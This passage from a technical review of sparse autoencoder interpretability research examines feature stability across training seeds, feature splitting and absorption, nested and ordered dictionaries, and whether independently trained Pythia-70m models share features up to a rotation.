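To check whether features return only because all the runs share a training procedure and a data order, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights. The proportion of stable features collapsed, and unstable features dominated across a wide range of cosine thresholds. The procedure alone therefore doesn't make features return, although a shared data order may still help when the network has structure for the SAEs to find.

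Many features of the random network still got high scores for how well explanations written by a language model predicted where the features fire. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) had already reported this problem.

In their ICML abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend using stability both as a check of this kind and as a filter for choosing features. The control is good evidence for the first use. Filtering is riskier, because a feature may fail to return even though it reflects something real in the network.

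### Different directions in a shared region

An unstable feature could be noise, or one of many ways to describe a part of the activation space that every run finds. Gerasimov and colleagues argue for the second explanation in three steps.

They first measure how many dimensions the unstable features occupy. The decoder directions of one run's unstable features form a matrix, whose singular values σⱼ measure how much the directions spread along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Dividing each σⱼ by their sum gives shares sⱼ, and the effective rank is

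ER = exp(−Σⱼ sⱼ ln sⱼ)

The effective rank (ER) is m if the spread is equal along m axes and zero along the rest. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the ER is about 450 to 500 for unstable features and about 620 for equally large samples of stable ones. The unstable features are therefore confined to a smaller region, but their ER is still more than half the number of dimensions.

The second step compares regions across seeds. The r main axes of one run's unstable features capture nearly as large a share of the squared length of another run's unstable features as they do of the first run's, even though few individual features match.

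Some of this overlap would arise by chance. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calibrates a similar measure on a protein model with 384 dimensions. Two bases of the same plane score 1.00 even if one is rotated relative to the other, while a random subspace of m dimensions scores about m/384. By the same reasoning, a random 500-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's activation space would capture about 65% of any direction's squared length. Activations also vary more along some axes than others, so even meaningless features could fall in the same region in every run.

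The third step partly answers this objection. A linear classifier trained on one run's decoder directions to separate unstable features from the rest works almost as well on another run. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is about 0.7, while labeling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. The unstable features therefore occupy a recognizable part of the space rather than merely following the dictionary's overall spread. This doesn't prove that the network stores meaningful features there.

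### A synthetic dictionary with a shared plane

In synthetic data the true features are known. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of 100 directions in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 are ordinary directions with no special relation to one another, and the other 20 all lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight directions picked at random. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 8 from several seeds. The ordinary features returned almost every time and closely matched the true ones. Features from the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25.

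Training an SAE only weakly favors the true directions in the plane. About half of the activations contain two or more of these directions, and the SAE receives only their sum. That sum is a point in the plane, and any two features on either side of it can reconstruct it exactly, whichever directions produced it.

About a third of the activations contain exactly one direction from the plane, and these do carry information about the true features. But getting the directions slightly wrong adds little error. If the 20 directions were evenly spaced, they would be 18 degrees apart. Rotating the whole set by 9 degrees, the worst case, would leave at most sin²(9°) = 2.4% of a direction's squared length unexplained. Many rotated sets therefore fit nearly equally well, and the random start can determine which one an SAE learns.

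However, the choice of directions within the plane can't fully explain a reappearance probability of 0.25. SAE codes can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point of a plane. At least half of all directions in the plane then lie within 46 degrees of one of the three, which is close enough to count as a match. If all the learned features lay in the plane, their reappearance probability should be about 0.5 or more. Some of them must therefore point partly out of the plane or go unused.

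A further test suggests that the true directions are present in the data but don't help the SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations on which exactly one unstable feature fired and added that feature's direction to the SAE's reconstruction error. If the SAE has the ordinary features right, this sum is close to the true direction from the plane. Clustering these vectors brought the decoder much closer to the true features, but when they froze the improved directions and retrained the encoder, explained variance didn't improve.

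They note that the synthetic model shows that a shared low-dimensional region is sufficient to produce unstable features, but not that every unstable feature in a real network arises this way.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that in Pythia and GPT-2, features with close neighbors in their own dictionary were more likely to return, and that closeness to neighbors was the best single predictor of stability. The plane example suggests the reverse. Twenty features in a plane have very close neighbors, so crowded features should be the unstable ones, which was also the paper's hypothesis. The two findings can both be right if the real unstable region is nothing like a plane. In a region with several hundred dimensions, features can be far from their neighbors, and two runs can learn directions that don't match at all.

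### Why a single rotation can't undo the choice

SAEs trained with different seeds learn different directions within one region of a fixed space, so a single rotation fails to align them for the same reason it fails with any two SAEs trained on the same activations. If one run's fan of directions is turned by 7 degrees relative to another's, rotating the plane back would also move ordinary features that already match. If there are several such regions, each would need its own correction.

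*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes this freedom as approximate, unlike the exact freedom to reorder or rescale an SAE's features. Each choice of directions within the region gives a slightly different loss.

### Concepts that form curves

Real concepts may give SAEs the same kind of freedom. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that many concepts aren't single directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week lie around a loop, and those for years, ages and temperatures also form smooth shapes. The paper calls these shapes manifolds.

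An SAE has to cover a curved shape with straight directions, which it can do in more than one way. For a circle around the origin, two perpendicular directions and their opposites can rebuild every point exactly, and so can the same four directions turned by any angle. Twelve directions can instead divide the circle into 30-degree arcs, with one feature for each arc, and the first arc can start anywhere. Bhalla and colleagues call the first solution capture and the second shattering. In Llama they mostly found a mixture, dilution, in which many partly redundant features cover overlapping stretches. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a cold-weather feature that fires at one end of the shape and an extreme-heat feature that fires at the other.

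Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SAEs from different seeds may be different but equally valid descriptions of the same shapes. This should apply best to quantities that vary continuously, because they have no natural boundaries between one feature and the next. The days of the week form seven separate clusters, so there is an obvious way to divide them into features. Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic experiments also fit the pattern in the table of SAE types. When each activation mixed a few shapes, the SAE captured them compactly at around k = 4, and a larger k led to dilution. In GPT-2, a larger k also makes more features unstable.

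The link to seeds is still a hypothesis because their experiments vary SAE type and sparsity rather than the seed. Also, many of GPT-2's unstable features concern spelling, and it isn't obvious that word beginnings such as "Tor" and "Div" lie on a smooth curve. One could test the link directly by finding a curve in the activations and checking whether the unstable features of several runs cover it differently.

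### Whether longer training helps

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the length of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then leveled off near 8%, which suggests that stopping too early is not the only cause of instability. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, puts more weight on the slow improvement in agreement between seeds. For a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the SAE's reconstruction loss stopped improving by about epoch 20. After that much training, dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their mean maximum cosine similarity then climbed for more than 1,000 epochs and leveled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse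 Autoencoders* also finds that decoder agreement keeps improving with longer training, and that agreement in what the features do improves even later.

In both accounts, longer training makes dictionaries more alike, but the improvement stops before they fully agree. The accounts differ mainly in what they measure. A reappearance probability changes only when features cross the 0.7 threshold, while a mean cosine also rises when features move closer without crossing it. The amounts of training are also hard to compare, because Liu counts passes over one dataset and Gerasimov and colleagues count tokens.

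An SAE that reconstructs well may therefore be far from its most repeatable state. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that on Pythia-70m at k = 64, the stable share of features that were clearly stable or unstable rose along an S-shaped curve, from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at a billion. At k = 256, almost no features were stable even after a billion tokens. Many never fired, but even among the active ones, only about 16% were stable.

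Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to interpret the plateau. As the data grows, an SAE trained on all of it and one trained on a random part of it converge to the same features if two main conditions hold. Training has to approach the lowest possible loss, and every SAE with that loss has to contain the same features up to their order. A plateau means at least one condition fails, but it doesn't show which. Runs could be stuck in different local minima, or the loss could have several equally good solutions, as in the synthetic plane, and more data would fix neither problem.

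### A dictionary pooled from many runs

Many features return in nearly every run, so Gerasimov and colleagues collect them into a single dictionary. To remove near-copies, they go through the features of several SAEs in order and keep a feature only if its cosine similarity with every feature already kept is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each remaining feature returns, initialize a new SAE with the 16,384 most frequent, and train it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

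The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Starting from the least frequent features worked much worse, and even a random start with the same brief training did better. On standard tests, the pooled SAE was slightly better at detecting concepts with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656), and its features had better explanations (0.850 against 0.818). It was slightly worse on two tests of targeted edits, one that removes a spurious correlation (0.258 against 0.269) and one that affects only one class (0.090 against 0.107).

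A dictionary selected for stable features will naturally contain many of them. The useful finding is that this selection barely worsens reconstruction, unlike switching from TopK to ReLU at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues limit the claim to this construction, which requires training several SAEs first, though a modest number is enough. One could test whether the method itself is repeatable by pooling each of two separate sets of runs into a dictionary and matching the two dictionaries.

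The brief training also undid some of the selection. In one example, every chosen feature started with a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3, but training lowered it for some of them because the reconstruction loss moved them toward directions that other runs rarely find. This is evidence that some unstable directions help reconstruction, and that TopK training tends to bring them back even when it starts from a stable dictionary.

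## Growing the dictionary on a fixed set of activations

Researchers choose the number of features in an SAE before training. A larger dictionary reconstructs the same activations better, but it changes some of the smaller one's features as well as adding new ones. Some old features reappear almost unchanged, some are split into several narrower ones, and some stop responding to part of what they used to detect.

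No symmetry maps a dictionary of one size onto a dictionary of another, because rotating or reordering features doesn't change how many there are. If one dictionary has 4,096 features and the other has 65,536, one-to-one matching can pair at most 6.25% of the larger dictionary's features, even if all of them refine features in the smaller one. Best match avoids this limit by letting several features in the larger dictionary match the same feature in the smaller one.

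### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature from a smaller dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in an SAE on the language model Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responds to tokens that start with a lowercase l and another to tokens that start with an uppercase L. Together they cover the tokens that a single "starts with L" feature would. The split does little harm as long as a researcher finds both features.

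Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the broad feature remains but stops firing on some of the tokens it should cover. In another SAE on the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seems to detect tokens starting with S. It does not fire on the token "short", where a feature for the word "short" fires instead. The word feature's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to detect an initial S. That is about a fifth of the main feature's cosine, but the word feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the word feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. The effect was no longer significant when they first deleted the "starts with S" component from the word feature's direction.

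A small calculation shows why sparsity favors both outcomes. Suppose a parent feature p is active on 100 tokens. Child a is also active on 45 of them, child b on another 45, and neither on the last 10. If the three directions are perpendicular, have length one and are always active with strength 1, the activations are p + a, p + b and p. Three dictionaries compare as follows:

| Dictionary | Active codes | Sum of codes | Squared error |
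|---|---|---|---|
| p, a, b | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| p, (p + a)/√2, (p + b)/√2 | 100 | 137 | 0 |
| (p + a)/√2, (p + b)/√2 | 100 | 134 | 5 |

The first dictionary uses two codes of 1 for p + a, while the others use a single code of 1.41. The second dictionary shows absorption: it reconstructs everything exactly with a lower sparsity penalty, but its parent feature is inactive on 90 of the 100 tokens where the parent is present. An SAE's linear encoder can learn this, for example by using the direction p − a − b, which gives 1 on p and 0 on p + a. The third dictionary shows splitting. It has no parent feature and represents each of the 10 remaining tokens with one of the specific features, with an error of 0.5. This frees one feature for another concept. The trade improves as the two children cover more of the parent's tokens.

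An SAE with room for only one feature here would learn a direction close to the parent, with a cosine of about 0.84. A larger dictionary has room for specific features. TopK doesn't penalize the sum of the codes, but it has a similar effect, because using one fewer active feature for part of a token's activation frees a slot that can reduce the error elsewhere.

Absorption can also occur without surplus features. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four features on synthetic data made from four perpendicular directions. The SAE recovered all four when the directions were active independently, but when one direction (the child) was active only together with another (the parent), it absorbed the parent into the child. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. These rates are probably underestimates, because their measure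 counts only cases where the main feature is inactive and one other feature clearly dominates.

### Stitching a small dictionary to a large one

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features between SAEs to find out which features of a larger SAE are new. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2's residual stream, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

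Their method, SAE stitching, starts by adding a feature of the larger SAE to the smaller one. Suppose the smaller SAE leaves an error vector e on some token, and the added feature contributes zd, its code times its decoder direction. The squared error then changes by

z² − 2z(e·d)

The error falls if e·d is greater than z/2, which means that more than half of the feature's contribution was missing, so the feature is new. If the smaller SAE already covers the feature, adding it represents the same information twice and raises the error.

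Testing every combination of features would take too long, so Leask and colleagues count a feature as new if its highest decoder cosine with the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. They chose this value by inspecting the data, but it also fits the rule above, since a single neighbor at a cosine of 0.707 captures half of the contribution. For two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the best cutoff was only 0.4, possibly because several neighbors can cover a feature together. Three mutually perpendicular neighbors, each with a cosine of 0.41, also capture half of the contribution.

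The 1,536-feature SAE has a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the 768-feature SAE have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error is 3.29 where this feature is active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error is 2.52 where it is active and 2.23 elsewhere, a gap only half as large. Of the larger SAE's features, 657 (43%) count as new, and adding them to the smaller SAE lowers its error by almost 10%. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a match at the same threshold, so differences between training runs can explain only a small part of the 43%.

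The remaining features overlap with old ones, so stitching has to swap them in instead of adding them. Leask and colleagues link every pair of features whose cosine exceeds the threshold, then swap each connected group together. For example, three new features may replace one old one. They went step by step from 768 features to 12,288 by adding the features that didn't overlap with old ones and then swapping the groups. Swaps almost always reduced the number of active features, but their effect on the error is less clear. Leask and colleagues report that swaps improved the error on average, but also that they generally raised it. Both could be true if a few swaps reduced the error by a large amount.

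In some groups, one feature of the larger SAE was linked to several in the smaller one, which even one-to-many matching can't represent. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with colored shapes. A small dictionary with three colors and three shapes needs two active features to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary with all nine combinations needs only one, although "blue square" adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

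### Taking features apart with a meta-SAE

If large dictionaries contain such combinations, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of on activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 features and was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It reconstructed each direction from about four of its features and explained 55% of the directions' variance.

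The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test, GPT-4o-mini had to pick the original feature from five candidates using explanations of the parts. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

The parts also resembled the features of ordinary small SAEs. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse. The earlier calculation may explain the resemblance, because the directions (p + a)/√2 and (p + b)/√2 both contain p, so a meta-SAE can recover the parent even after it has disappeared from the dictionary.

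The 45% of variance left unexplained means that many large-dictionary features aren't just sums of a few coarser ones. Breaking a direction into parts also doesn't show that the network uses those parts separately. But together the two methods make a strong case against training ever larger SAEs in the hope of finding one correct list of features, because stitching shows that small dictionaries miss information and meta-SAEs show that many features in a large one are combinations. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one for the task. In their tests of how well a single feature detects a known concept, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset.

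### Seed overlap as dictionaries grow

On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained from different seeds shared a smaller fraction of their features as the dictionaries grew. Their headline figures (42% shared at about 33,000 features, 30% at about 131,000) fit this trend but come from different models.

Gerasimov and colleagues got more mixed results when they trained TopK SAEs of three sizes on three layers of three models. The table gives the percentages of stable and unstable features at 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features, in that order:

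| Model | Layer | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 33.9, 35.6, 38.7 | 21.9, 16.1, 8.8 |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 44.7, 44.0, 43.2 | 8.0, 6.6, 5.1 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 48.4, 47.0, 43.3 | 3.1, 3.5, 4.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 42.1, 55.8, 63.4 | 13.6, 10.9, 4.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 51.3, 56.9, 31.6 | 6.2, 9.6, 46.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 46.1, 52.7, 45.6 | 6.4, 7.7, 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 65.3, 64.7, 58.8 | 4.2, 2.7, 2.1 |
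| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 56.3, 54.8, 48.2 | 1.3, 1.2, 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 68.1, 62.9, 50.9 | 0.5, 0.8, 2.0 |

The stable share fell from the smallest dictionary to the largest in seven of the nine cases, but the unstable share rose in only five. Both shares fell at layer 7 of GPT-2 and Gemma, so a larger share of features returned in some runs but not in others. At layer 4 of GPT-2 and Pythia, the larger dictionaries were clearly more repeatable. The jump to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia is so far from the other values that it may come from a problem with those runs.

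The matching rules may explain part of the disagreement. A larger dictionary offers more candidates for a best match, including near-copies that splitting creates. This makes it easier to find a match under Gerasimov and colleagues' rule, but helps less under Paulo and Belrose's stricter one-to-one rule.

A larger dictionary also gets less training per feature. If k features are active on each of T tokens, each of the F features fires kT/F times on average. Leask and colleagues trained all their SAEs on 300 million tokens, so the average feature fired about 14 million times in the smallest and 134,000 times in the largest. Longer training raises seed overlap, so undertraining may explain some of the decline in overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in larger dictionaries. Separating the effect of undertraining from that of dictionary size would require increasing the number of tokens in proportion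 to the dictionary.

Sparsity also affects seed overlap, but it is easier to rule out. In a TopK SAE, k can stay the same as the dictionary grows. With a sparsity penalty, the number of active features can change, but it stayed between 42 and 44 in Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs with 3,072 or more features.

Paulo and Belrose argued that absorption isn't the main cause of the effect of dictionary size. An earlier EleutherAI blog post had suggested it as an explanation, since different runs could absorb different words. But absorption also increases with longer training and with fewer active features. If it were the main cause, both changes should make seeds agree less, but they make them agree more. Paulo and Belrose also found no absorption in their own SAEs, though this is weaker evidence, because the standard test was designed for the residual stream and they used MLP outputs.

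### Nested and ordered dictionaries

Splitting and absorption may come from the training objective rather than from size itself. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one dictionary whose first features must also work as a smaller dictionary. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors for several nested sizes m:

L = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

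Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features alone. Their main SAE has 65,536 features and contains smaller dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features.

In the earlier calculation, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent p but neither child. On p + a, its error is 1 if the parent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption would stop the parent from firing on 90 tokens, which would now add 90 to the smallest dictionary's error.

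Bussmann and colleagues saw this difference in SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 features, the female-words feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had a feature of its own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features also had a feature for "Lily", but its female-words feature still fired on the name.

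On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The ordinary SAE spread the information about each first letter over three features on average, while the Matryoshka SAE used one. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. As the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all tests, while other types often got worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also describes these gains but argues that nesting doesn't fully solve the problems of SAEs.

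Nesting keeps coarse features in place as finer ones are added, but only within a single SAE. The first 2,048 features belong to all five nested dictionaries, so they don't need to be matched across those sizes. An SAE trained with another seed could still learn different coarse features.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) tested this across seeds in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. Their Ordered SAE is the extreme case of nesting, in which every prefix of the dictionary is treated as a dictionary of its own. Its loss still has the rotation symmetry, because rotating the activations and the SAE together rotates every partial reconstruction, but reordering the features now changes the loss. Feature matching already ignores order, so fixing the order can't by itself raise the seed overlap, which rises only if the SAEs learn more similar directions.

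Wang and colleagues state a theorem that an Ordered SAE with the lowest possible loss recovers the true features, from most to least frequent. It assumes exact, sufficiently sparse data and a dictionary that meets the spark condition. But a small example contradicts it. Let the true features be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with the first at least as common and only one active at a time. Let the loss give weight 0.8 to the error using the first feature alone and 0.2 to the error using the full dictionary. On tokens with the second feature, the true dictionary has an error of 1 with the first feature alone and 0 in full, for a loss of 0.8. Representing those tokens by the first feature, with a code of 0.6, gives an error of 0.64 in both cases and so a lower loss. With equal weights, the true dictionary would beat this alternative (0.5 against 0.64), so the weights matter. Wang and colleagues list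 sensitivity to them as a limitation.

In a synthetic test with 100 true features, the Ordered SAE recovered them much better than ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs. Its average matched cosine with the true directions was 0.81, compared with about 0.5 for the other two. Its average matched cosine between seeds was 0.66, compared with 0.57 for the ordinary SAE.

The results on language models are weaker. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 features and nine seeds, the earliest features of the Ordered SAE were more consistent than those of the Matryoshka SAEs, but its later features and its dictionary as a whole were less consistent. On Pythia-70m, the Ordered SAE was more consistent than a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen nested sizes only for about the first 128 features, and a Matryoshka SAE with fixed sizes was more consistent than both. Ordering therefore seems to make a small set of coarse features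 more consistent while making the rest less so.

A shared seed can easily hide this problem. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of Ordered SAEs from the same seed on two different text collections. The average matched cosine over the whole dictionary was 0.8, and the features kept almost exactly the same order. The researchers suspect that the later features had barely moved from their starting positions. Testing whether coarse features survive growth would require training nested SAEs of several total sizes from different seeds, then matching only their first few thousand features.

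## Nine independently trained Pythia-70m models and the search for one rotation

McCann compared nine versions of Pythia-70m that differ only in their model seed, so both the networks and their coordinates differ. An SAE trained on one version failed on the activations of the others until McCann rotated them. McCann concludes that the models learn the same features in randomly rotated coordinates. The experiment is good evidence that a rotation brings the activations closer together, but much weaker evidence that the features are the same.

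The models come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which retrained small language models from many seeds. Each Pythia-70m has six layers and 512 coordinates. The seed sets both the starting weights and the way documents are packed into training sequences, so no two models see quite the same data. The models compute only roughly the same function, although McCann describes them as computing the same one. On multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement between models from different seeds was about 0.5 at the end of training, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A rotated copy would give identical answers, so no exact rotation can turn one of these models into another.

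### The Procrustes fit

McCann ran 256 passages of 256 tokens through the models and recorded the residual stream at seven sites, from the input of the first layer to the output of the last. The SAEs have 4,096 features, eight times the number of coordinates. One model serves as the anchor. To compare another model with it at some site, let the rows of A be that model's activations and the rows of B the anchor's activations for the same tokens, both with their means subtracted. The Procrustes rotation is the orthogonal matrix R that minimizes

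‖AR − B‖²

R stands on the right because the activations are rows. Expanding the square gives ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB), and only the last term depends on R. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, so write AᵀB = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries σᵢ ≥ 0. Then

tr(RᵀAᵀB) = Σᵢ σᵢzᵢᵢ, with Z = VᵀRᵀU

Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is largest when Z is the identity, which gives

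R = UVᵀ

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses the same solution within a single language model to align its activations on text in another language with its activations on the English version.

For example, let A contain (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and let B contain the same points after a 90-degree turn: (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Then AᵀB has rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0), its singular values are 8 and 2, and R has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the 90-degree turn. Without the last two points in each set, the singular values are 8 and 0, and R could also have rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), because the data determine the rotation only in directions where the activations vary.

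These are the results for Pythia-70m, as ranges of the averages at the seven sites:

| Measure, anchor's SAE on another model | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Firing correlation with the anchor | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a firing correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

McCann ran the same test on toy models with two layers, 64 coordinates and about 104,000 parameters each. The models read strings of three kinds of brackets, track the nesting depth and check whether the strings are valid. Five of the models shared frozen input and output weights. An SAE from one of them scored below zero on the others at every internal site before the rotation, and between 0.976 and 0.990 after it. For five more models that shared no trained weights, the scores were between −1.53 and −0.58 before the rotation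 and between 0.965 and 0.987 after it.

McCann (2026) states the conclusion most strongly in the title of a forum post about the experiments, *Features of SAEs are universal - but only up to an unknown random rotation*. McCann proposes that two models have learned the same feature if some rotation matches their residual spaces. But a rotation can match two sets of activations well overall even if individual features in one model have no counterparts in the other.

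### What explained variance leaves open

The explained variance in the table measures how well the SAE reconstructs the rotated activation it receives, not how closely that activation matches the anchor's for the same token. Suppose the anchor's SAE has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1). On some token, the anchor's activation is (1, 0) and the other model's rotated activation is (0, 1). The SAE reconstructs both perfectly, although a different feature fires in each case. Explained variance therefore shows that the rotated activations fall in a region the SAE can reconstruct, which is a much weaker result than token-by-token agreement.

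McCann's own baseline shows that a high reconstruction score is weak evidence that an SAE has found sparse features. For the toy model, Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98. McCann describes this as noise reconstructing the activations better than the other models do, which can't be literally right, because independent noise of this kind would score −1. The scores make sense if the SAE received the noise as input and reconstructed it. Such noise has no sparse features, so an SAE can score 0.94 or more on data that contain none of the features it is supposed to detect.

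A rotation could therefore raise the toy scores to nearly their reported level just by aligning the two models' directions of largest variance. The rotated activations scored 0.976 to 0.990, which overlaps the range for noise. McCann gives no noise baseline for Pythia, where the scores after rotation are lower and more varied.

Li's frozen random decoders had already shown that high explained variance is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features, and a test with known features supports this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE types they tried explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions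 were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them, while a BatchTopK SAE that explained about 67% of the variance recovered only three of the 3,200.

They also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while forcing each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. With a JumpReLU SAE and about 160 active features per token, this lowered explained variance only from 0.85 to 0.79. Keeping the directions fixed throughout training lowered it to 0.58.

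Firing correlation is a stricter test. McCann ran the anchor's SAE on both models and correlated each feature's codes across tokens. Both sets of codes come from the same SAE, so differences between SAE seeds can't lower the correlation, and an exact rotation would give a correlation of 1. The observed averages of 0.25 to 0.44 are far above the uncorrected ones, so the rotation carries information about individual features. But a correlation of 0.44 means a feature's firing in one model accounts for only about 19% of the variance in its firing in the other. At the worst site, 85% of features have a correlation of 0.5 or less.

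McCann interprets these results as showing that a rotation explains most of the difference between the models, leaving a small remainder. The remainder looks small when measured by explained variance but large when measured by firing patterns. Some of this gap may come from the SAE's nonlinearity, because a small error in an activation can push a feature below its threshold and switch it off. The low correlations therefore neither prove that the models have different features nor support the claim that the features are the same.

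The toy model gives further evidence against a complete match. McCann took predictions of how much each component matters in one model and tested them on the others, which shared its input and output weights. The correlation was between 0.52 and 0.69, below the threshold of 0.99 that McCann had set in advance. An extensive search over rotations and reorderings also failed to make the weights match. McCann concludes that a rotation relates the activations but not the weights that produce them.

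### Fitting and scoring on the same text

McCann describes fitting the rotation on a single batch of activations and then applying the SAE to the rotated activations, but doesn't mention using separate text for scoring. The Pythia SAEs were trained and evaluated on the same 256 passages. The scores are therefore probably too high, but the rotation is unlikely to be the main reason. A rotation of 512 coordinates has 130,816 free parameters, and the 65,536 activations contain about 34 million numbers. The SAE has about 4.2 million weights, so it has much more room to fit peculiarities of this text.

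A score of −2.11 before the rotation is lower than the −1 of unrelated noise, so something else must add to the error. One likely source is the difference between the two models' mean activations. An SAE learns the mean of its own model, partly through the decoder bias. If the means are large compared with the variation around them, a wrong mean alone can produce a strongly negative score. The Procrustes fit subtracts both means before finding the rotation, so comparing the scores before and after the fit doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the rotation.

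At the other end of the range, the anchor's SAE scored 0.75 at one site without correction. If the two models' coordinates there differ by a random rotation, the SAE was reconstructing activations in directions it was not trained on. A dictionary that can do this covers the whole space fairly evenly, and its explained variance is weak evidence of which directions it contains.

### Whether the rotations are uniformly random

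McCann also claims that the fitted rotations are uniform random draws, meaning that every rotation is equally likely. The evidence is three checks on 56 fits, which pair each of eight models with the anchor at seven sites.

The distance between a rotation and the identity depends only on the rotation's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries:

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

For a uniform random rotation, the trace has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so with d = 512 the distance should be close to √1024 = 32, give or take 0.03. McCann found an average of 31.99. This shows that coordinate axes end up, on average, perpendicular to where they started, so the two models don't share their coordinates. Any rotation with a trace near zero would give about the same distance, so the match doesn't show that the rotations are random.

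The eigenvalues of a rotation lie on the unit circle in the complex plane, and those of a large random rotation are spread almost evenly around it. McCann pooled the 28,672 eigenvalues from all 56 fits and compared their angles with those of simulated random rotations. The test statistic was the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It was 0.0027, with a p-value of 1.000. But the test assumes independent data points, and eigenvalues of random rotations repel one another, which spaces them more evenly. The same number of independent points would typically give a gap of about 0.013. McCann also tested each fit separately, and all 56 p-values were about 1. If the rotations were random, valid p-values would be spread between 0 and 1, so these results mainly show that the test doesn't suit the data.

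Even a perfectly uniform spectrum wouldn't prove that a rotation is random. The matrix that moves each coordinate to the next position, and the last coordinate to the first, isn't random, but its eigenvalues are evenly spaced. For d = 4, they are 1, i, −1 and −i. For d = 512, the matrix's trace is 0 and its distance from the identity is exactly 32, so it passes both checks.

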